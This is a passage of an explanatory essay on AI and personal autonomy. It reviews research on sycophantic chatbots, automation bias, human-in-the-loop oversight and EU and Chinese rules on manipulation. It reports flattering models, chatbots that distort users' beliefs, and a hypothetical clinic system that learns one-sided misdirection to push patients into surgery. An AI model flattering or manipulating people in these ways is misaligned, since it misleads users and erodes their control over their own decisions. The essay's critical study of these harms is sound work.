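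These results are intentions that people reported right after a chat, and nobody checked who apologised. The comparison was also between a flattering AI and an unflattering one. In the written scenarios, the unflattering reply sided with the people who thought the user was wrong, so part of the gap may be due to criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without AI, and found a result that most experts did not expect. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with one told to be more sycophantic.

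The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet on average it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) compared with people who had decided alone. The more sycophantic model weakened this effect but did not make the gap significantly wider than it was without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

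The likely explanation is that even a flattering model's answers include points the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary model were somewhat more accurate. If the man with the tumour leans towards surgery and the system gives him eight arguments for it and five against, three of the objections may still be new to him.

The convergence is harder to interpret in tasks without a correct answer, because people may have thought about their options more fully or may have drifted towards the model's usual answers. Participants felt more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but the man was also confident after months of frightening conversation. In his situation, some convergence would be a bad sign, because men who dread incontinence and men who dread cancer should end up with different treatments. A system that brought their choices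 closer together could be leading some of them away from their own values.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues asked about people's own quarrels, where their self-image was at stake, while Conlon and Schwardmann set tasks that gave people little reason to feel accused. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that more sycophancy made advice less effective at correcting people's leanings, which is consistent with the result about quarrels. The findings on what users want do differ. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering model, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some flattery but find a lot of it irritating.

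Both studies measured the effects of short chats. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) ran for three weeks and 12 sessions, and its title states its main finding. If that finding is right, flattery could reduce autonomy without the effect being visible in any single decision. A man who finds his friends tiresome compared with his chatbot will consult them less, and they are the people most likely to tell him that he has become obsessed with his tumour.

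Evidence also suggests that people weigh the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants deferred to an AI system's moral advice but seldom adopted it when its justification was bad, which is roughly what a reasons-responsive theory requires. The paper also cites a study in which people said they had followed an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, so this kind of advice does affect important decisions.

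### Evidence from real conversations

In experiments, researchers pick the topic and pay people to take part. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The second condition is close to what Prunkl calls authenticity.

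Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on whether it could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgments, and whether the user was handing over actions that depend on values. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

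Severe potential was rare, and its most common form, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In those cases, the model usually endorsed something the user already believed and less often made something up. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software.

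The 5% figure for people who ask about their health may include some who lose no autonomy. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself, and that an ordinary doctor has the same kind of potential to disempower, since she controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness. If the man with the tumour decided on reflection to leave the choice to the system, as Dworkin would allow, his conversation might well count towards the 5%.

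For that reason the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, about one in 5,600, users had acted against their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even these small percentages can mean that many people are affected.

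Users did not seem to mind at the time. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. Their share of that set also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### How much regret can prove

Regret is the best sign in these studies that a person did something that was not really their own, but it often has another cause. Someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex-partner may regret it only because the reply was cold. "It wasn't me" is therefore better evidence than "I regretted it instantly", which may be about how the message turned out rather than whose it was. A man who fully understands that surgery carries a 15% risk of incontinence might calmly choose it and bitterly regret it when he becomes incontinent,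 but the decision would still have been his own.

A count based on regret will also tend to miss the people whom a system has influenced most thoroughly. Most of the users who acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them, so they had no regrets. The man whose tumour would never have harmed him may be grateful for his surgery for the rest of his life. Other users may regret what they did but never tell the chatbot. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a probable lower bound.

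Christman's account suggests that a better sign is how people react when they learn how their opinion arose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came close to testing this when they told writers afterwards that the assistant was biased. This did not change the writers' attitudes, which could indicate endorsement, but learning that an assistant was biased is different from learning that it moved your own view by half a point. A closer test would be to show each writer her answers from before and after using the assistant, along with its suggestions, and ask which answer she wanted to keep.

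Few studies set out to examine autonomy itself. *Ethical challenges to patient autonomy in the era of artificial intelligence* (Mohammadnejad et al., 2026), a systematic review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, found only 14 studies on AI and patَients' autonomy published between January 2010 and June 2025 that met its criteria. The review groups them into themes, such as covert influence and inequality, and calls for validated ways of measuring autonomy.

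*Artificial Intelligence and Patient Autonomy in Obesity Treatment Decisions* used the Ideal Patient Autonomy Scale with 273 patients, 74 physicians and 55 dieticians, and asked for their views on statements such as that the patient should decide or that AI knows best. Even with an autonomy scale, a survey like this may not measure whether anyone has lost autonomy, because someone could strongly agree that patients should decide and still let an app decide for them.

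Studies of AI in *shared decision making*, where doctor and patient choose a treatment together, are closest to the tumour case. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a review that found 39 publications on AI in joint care planning. They ranged from trials to conceptual papers and differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall effect.

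## Does a human in the loop really decide?

Suppose the hospital's AI system has prepared a surgery referral for the man with the tumour, and the referral takes effect only once his doctor signs it. She is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve, or can change, what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. People seem to want this safeguard. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for various imagined tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

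But a person can take the last step without controlling the outcome. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 people on what users do when an assistant drafts a different letter from the one they asked for. The instruction was to cancel, but the assistant wrote a letter of suspension, and 75% of the people who received this draft sent it. Eleven of the senders said they still wanted to cancel, so they had carried out the assistant's decision instead of their own. The rest are harder to interpret, because some may have decided that a suspension would do.

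### Authority without control

A doctor can do little with her power to refuse an AI's recommendation if the screen shows only "surgery recommended" and she lacks the information to question it.

She may also have the information but be afraid to act on it. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids (strong painkillers) might be addicted to them. It uses the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who learns that the painkillers were for the patient's dog has a good reason to ignore the warning. But if she prescribes more than NarxCare advises, she risks being labelled an "overprescriber", and could then lose her medical licence or even be prosecuted. She still writes the prescription, but few doctors would risk their careers to overrule the system.

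Agreeing with a system can also protect a person from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Among borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that judges face less blame for a mistake when they follow the recommendation, since they can cite it if the defendant commits another crime. If so, a recommendation may change a judge's decision without changing her opinion of the defendant.

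### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a doctor with good information and nothing to fear may have automation bias, which can lead her to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured how often 28 pathology experts dropped a correct answer for an AI system's wrong one. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the system's estimates visible. The AI improved their results overall, but they made this error in about 7% of assessments. Everyone did the task alone first, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of these changes. On average, the system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one.

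The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, they relied on the AI more and their errors seemed to get larger, but they did not abandon correct answers more often. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, which suggests that a doctor's confidence in a referral is poor evidence that she has checked it.

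People also reject good advice, in some settings more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them harder to mislead, but it didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment did not cover problems that people miss because a system fails to mention them.

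Judges do not simply obey algorithms either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes frequent overrides in several studies and a trial in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. But a rate of agreement doesn't show whether the judges were in control, because they might have reached most of the same decisions without the algorithm.

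The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. So the hospital cannot take 7%, or any other published figure, as the rate at which its own doctors will sign bad referrals.

### Getting people to think before they agree

Explaining a system's recommendation can help people catch its mistakes, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A proposed route through a maze is easy to check, but a doctor checking a recommendation of surgery would have to repeat most of the analysis.

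Another remedy is to make people stop and think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice through "cognitive forcing functions", such as making users commit to an answer before they see the system's. In an experiment on nutrition decisions with 199 online workers, these functions reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. People who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited most, and participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

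Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected a text. A partial explanation, which left them to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. One would expect this if people mainly need an easy way to check the answer.

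Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The remedies helped in seven experiments, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, who may behave quite differently from a doctor with a patient waiting. Communications of the ACM quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such interruptions more readily than consumers would. That is plausible, but willingness to use a method is not evidence that it works. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that most experiments on over-reliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers, unlike the man's choice between treatments.

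Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, suggest that forcing may achieve so little because the system still does its analysis separately from the doctor. Even if she writes down her own view first, she must reason backwards from the system's finished answer to make sense of it. They prefer systems that leave more of the analysis to the person. One kind lays out evidence for and against each option without recommending any. Another, called a reflection machine, only asks questions, such as what test result would make the doctor reconsider. Their paper is conceptual and does not test whether doctors decide better with these systems.

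### Is the pair better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So a common argument for keeping a human in the loop, that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes, did not hold on average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the pair beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was the stronger partner, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

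Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments on generative AI. They report much the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

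The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores slightly overstates how good that performer is when the two are close. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that people often lower the performance of a stronger AI system.

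Team accuracy, the combined accuracy of a doctor and an AI system, doesn't show who made the decisions. A doctor who thought hard about every case might score lower than one who approved every recommendation, despite being far more in control. The second doctor would match the system's score exactly and contribute nothing. A hospital that wants its doctors to exercise judgment therefore can't rely on team accuracy to check whether they do.

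### Correcting the machine or working apart

Buijsman and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from the job people are given, which is typically to look for mistakes after an AI system has answered. This is dull when mistakes are rare and hard when they are subtle. They cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants wrote it themselves. They also cite evidence that drivers of self-driving cars react more slowly the more they trust the car. Drivers who still steer, while the system only nudges the wheel and the pedal, don't show this delay.

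Buijsman and colleagues' best example of a different arrangement is a Swedish breast-screening study (Dembrower et al., 2023). They say two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the study one radiologist and one AI system read it separately. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. The change saved a lot of work and led to more cancers being found.

A calculation with invented figures shows why it matters that the radiologist and the AI system work separately. Suppose each catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so counting a flag from either one catches 96% of cancers. It also raises the share of healthy women wrongly flagged to nearly 10%. If the radiologist saw the system's answer first and tended to agree with it, she would miss many of the cancers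 it missed, and the pair would do little better than the system alone.

False alarms are acceptable when they lead to another test, but it would not be acceptable for a hospital to operate whenever either the doctor or the system recommended surgery. If their recommendations for the man's treatment differ, somebody has to compare them, and the doctor is again judging the machine's work. She is better placed to do so than if she had seen its answer first, because she has formed her own view and kept in practice.

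The 2026 meta-analysis lends this proposal some support, since pairs did better when the human and the AI divided the work. But in those experiments they handled, for example, different parts of a task, whereas the Swedish radiologist and AI system did the same task separately. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

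Buijsman and colleagues propose two kinds of warning for cases where people and AI must work on the same problem. Some would alert the user that the system may be unreliable, for instance because a patient is unlike those in its training data. Others would give the user a reason to reach a different conclusion, such as a note that some of the painkillers came from a vet. Software can already detect unusual cases, but there is little evidence yet on whether such warnings improve people's decisions. If most of the warnings were false alarms, doctors would probably learn to ignore them.

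They also want professionals to practise regularly without AI, as pilots do without autopilot, and want systems to interrupt users occasionally so that users notice whether their values are shifting. They know of no results on whether such training helps people cope with AI systems that fail without warning, and they say the interruptions need more testing too. Separating the roles of person and machine is therefore the best supported of their proposals, though the evidence comes from a few tasks in which the two jobs were easy to separate.

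### When may an institution restrict overrides?

If people often get worse results by overruling a good system, a hospital or court might want to limit their power to do so. The man with the tumour may still refuse surgery, however good the system is, because it is his body. But a doctor or judge has discretion for the sake of other people, and if she uses it badly, they have a reason to want her to have less of it.

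Bail decisions provide unusually direct evidence of how well professionals use their discretion when an algorithm advises them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. Lenient judges will see more misconduct (missed court dates or arrests for new crimes) however well they choose whom to release. To account for this, they compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

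Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reach the judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent crime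 by someone else on release.

*Man and machine* points out that there were only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. That is too few to say with confidence what makes a judge good at overriding. The finding that most overrides did harm is much firmer, if misconduct is the right thing to count.

The law in this city does require judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their social cost. But people may want more from a judge than bail law requires. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists reasons for keeping judicial discretion, including individual justice, the legitimacy of human judgment, and errors or oddities in the data. A judge who releases a mother of small children instead of a slightly safer defendant may have made a humane choice, but it will count as a mistake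 if she misses her court date.

A recommendation can also reflect a questionable goal. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, found that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A system that predicts misconduct accurately can still recommend detaining too many people, because its recommendations also depend on someone's decision about how much risk justifies detention.

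Unmeasured goals are a bigger problem in medicine. Suppose a doctor overrides a system's recommendation of surgery because her patient, a man with cancer, dreads incontinence more than most patients do. If the hospital judges overrides by how often cancer spreads, hers will look like a mistake. But she was carrying out his decision, so forbidding the override would limit his control over his own treatment as well as her discretion. The case for restricting her is much stronger when she overrules the system about a fact, such as how fast the tumour is growing, and has a poor record on such facts.

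Another objection to forbidding overrides is that it weakens accountability. If the hospital forbids them and an operation goes wrong, the doctor can fairly say that she had no choice. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes responsibility for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as still unresolved, philosophically and legally. But the same objection applies to a human in the loop who has no real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one standard under which people can assign responsibility only if they can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. A doctor who signs forty referrals an hour does not meet that standard, and her signature does not protect the patient, even though it lets the hospital blame her.

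Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone, because people differ so much in skill. A hospital could therefore require a second opinion when a doctor with a poor record overrules the system on a medical fact, but leave her free to follow her patient's wishes. This would take time but still allow good overrides. Punishing doctors for how often they disagree with the system, as labeling them "overprescribers" could do, discourages both good and bad overrides.

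### The person the decision is about

Nearly all this research is about the doctor or the judge. Ji complains that it neglects the person being judged, and that criticism applies well to the studies of reliance, which compare a user's answer with the correct one. A judge could score perfectly on such a measure even if a defendant never learned that his file contained someone else's arrest.

Ji also argues that a system exercises power before any human reviews a case, because it has already turned "need" into a predicted cost or "merit" into a score. A caseworker who can overrule the score may still think of the applicant in its terms. Checking the score more carefully would not help someone whose need it was never designed to capture.

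A skilled professional is often the best protection for people who are too ill or frightened to argue for themselves, but she can protect them only from errors she knows about. The NarxCare patient is the person most likely to know why veterinary painkillers are on his record. He can correct the mistake only if someone shows him the warning and asks about it, and if the doctor who believes him can prescribe without endangering her licence.

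## What limits do laws and AI developers set now?

In the European Union, two sets of rules would apply to the hospital's tumour system. One limits how an AI system may influence people, and the other requires a human to take part in certain decisions.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans manipulation by AI only if several conditions are all met. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists four and adds that a causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts that link as a fifth. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

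First, somebody must place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. That covers both the company that develops the tumour system and the hospital that deploys it. The Act exempts purely personal use, so it does not cover a daughter who uses a chatbot at home to scare her father out of an operation, though the chatbot's developer could still be in breach.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act defines none of these terms. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which means drawing a person's attention to some content so that they miss other content. A system might fit that description if it talked every evening about how cancers spread and so kept the man from noticing how slowly his own tumour was likely to grow.

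Under the Commission's guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human meant to manipulate anyone, because a system may learn manipulative methods from its training data or from a training process that rewards whatever works. This matches the view of philosophers who hold that manipulation does not require intent. A technique can also be unlawful even if people know about it, since Recital 29 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

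Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A chatbot that gives false information by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider warned users and built in safeguards. But the Commission allows this only where the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health.

The technique must then have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission takes "appreciably" to mean substantially, but it sets a high standard for an informed decision. The person has to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and even how the AI system might affect their own behaviour, which few patients who use a chatbot understand.

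As in EU consumer law, an authority can show that the technique was likely to change the behaviour of an average member of the group it targets. It need not prove that anyone's behaviour actually changed. Where a system tailors its messages to each user, the authority may consider the likely effect on a particular individual instead.

The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and it may fall on someone other than the person influenced. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor. The causal link is missing if, for example, a man becomes depressed because of events in his private life that the provider could not have foreseen.

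### Lawful persuasion and two tumour systems

The ban on manipulation does not cover what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion". A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but has to be open about the system's purpose, give accurate and relevant information, and help people judge for themselves. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. Consent can make subliminal techniques acceptable, as when people freely choose a language-learning system knowing that it uses them. The Commission also accepts such techniques in psychological treatment if they meet legal and medical standards, including the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative.

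The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other's expense. Who benefits is a poor test by itself, because an honest car dealer profits from a sale, and a paternalistic app may manipulate users entirely for the users' own benefit.

Suppose a chain of private clinics trains an AI system that advises tumour patients to maximise surgery bookings, and the system learns to emphasise cancers that spread and omit how slowly low-risk tumours grow. A rival system also recommends surgery, but it says it gives most weight to survival, shows the risks of both treatments and accepts a patient's refusal. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the guidelines.

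| Condition | System trained to maximise bookings | System that recommends openly |
|---|---|---|
| Covered practice | Yes, the clinics use it on patients | Yes |
| Banned technique | Yes, misdirection learned in training | No, it discloses its aim and gives accurate figures |
| Material distortion | Yes, if men like him would otherwise have chosen monitoring | No, he can weigh both treatments |
| Significant harm | Probably, because incontinence can be permanent | Possibly, since some men will still become incontinent |
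| Causal link | Yes, if the one-sided talk plausibly led to the bookings | No, there is no banned technique to cause the harm |
| Result | Probably prohibited | Lawful persuasion |

The clinics' best defence would be about harm. Under the invented risks used earlier, of every 1,000 men the system steers from monitoring into surgery, about 150 become incontinent and about 20 avoid a cancer that spreads. The clinics could point out that the Commission weighs temporary discomfort against long-term health benefit in its example of a chatbot that helps people stop smoking.

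Lasting incontinence is much worse than the discomfort of giving up cigarettes, so this defence would probably fail. But an authority that weighed the 150 men against the 20 would have to decide how bad incontinence is, the judgment the system took away from the patients. The clinics might also say that a surgeon explained the risks before each operation. The authority would then have to find out whether one conversation could undo months of fear.

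### Extra protection for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or particular social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if there is also material distortion of behavior and significant harm. The system does not have to use a manipulative technique or impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that this ability may already be limited. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for dangerous climbs and a system that targets older people with expensive medical treatments.

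The list does not include fear of cancer. The Commission also leaves out loneliness, because anybody may experience it. To be prohibited, a system that exploited the man's fear would therefore have to meet all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a), unless it also exploited, for instance, a memory that had weakened with age.

National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

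### The duty to keep a human involved

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that punished its doctors for overriding the system would arguably fail that requirement. But Article 14 covers what the design makes possible, and a doctor with all these abilities may still approve bad advice.

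These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that recommends cancer treatment would normally be a medical device, so the later date would apply to the tumour system.

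Even then, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A company that sold the tumour system to private clinics in July 2028 might never have to comply with Article 14 if it made no significant design changes. The Omnibus also softened a duty that affects oversight. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support such knowledge, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

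### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

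In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a computer's score. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

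The same reasoning might help the man if the hospital's system scored him as a poor candidate for monitoring and his doctor nearly always followed such scores. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and a doctor may agree with most scores because she has reached the same conclusions independently. Article 22 also covers only decisions that others make about a person. If the man follows a recommendation he has read, he has made the decision and the article doesn't help him, even if the system frightened him.

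National data protection authorities enforce Article 22, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the article. One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. White & Case reports that the amendments are still under negotiation, so the original text and the SCHUFA judgment stand.

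### China's rules on human-like AI

China has written separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. They took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025. The draft takes quite a different approach from the EU's, although some details may have changed in the final text.

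The draft would forbid providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. They could not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make users dependent. They would have to tell users they are talking to an AI system, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. Providers of large services would have to carry out their own safety assessments and report to the provincial regulator.

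The draft's ban on inducing unreasonable decisions does not separately require significant harm, so it covers more than Article 5(1)(a). But someone has to judge which decisions are unreasonable. An official who thinks surgery foolish for a low-risk tumour could find fault with the man's choice itself, as is also possible under some substantive theories of autonomy. The EU avoids this problem by asking whether he would have decided differently without the manipulation. Under the draft, providers must also use training data in line with "core socialist values", which adds an influence the state prefers to a law that protects users from others.

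Its rule against designing for dependence is the more promising part. Most European provisions concern a particular decision, but someone who talks to a system every evening may lose the habit of consulting anyone else long before they make such a decision.

### What developers say they will do

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. OpenAI also says it will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The rule against steering applies whether or not the steering causes harm. A model that drifted into one-sided talk about spreading cancers would break the rule even if the man ended up with the treatment that suited him best.

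Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects that the person would be upset to find out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. It also accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection.

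These tests resemble Christman's and have the same difficulty with the contented victim, since a man whom the system had thoroughly frightened might not be upset to learn what it had done. The constitution also limits what businesses can do with Claude. A clinic, for example, may restrict it to certain topics but may not have it manipulate patients against their interests.

Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation mainly as a large-scale danger. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets a "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Manipulating one patient into a needless operation would fall far below that level. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at the company take a broader view in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms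 from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). The paper separates harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm done in the process, such as the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever they end up choosing.

The companies mostly check themselves. They train models to follow these documents and then test them, and a user whose chatbot breaks the rules has no tribunal to go to. A written rule also does little without a test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model extremely flattering, although the *Model Spec* already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI later said that some testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Anthropic has at least looked at what happens in practice, as some of its employees helped write the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations.

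The EU puts some outside pressure on AI developers. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The Legal 500 notes that the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But the code focuses on manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it also doesn't address the manipulation of a single patient.

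### Lost autonomy without significant harm

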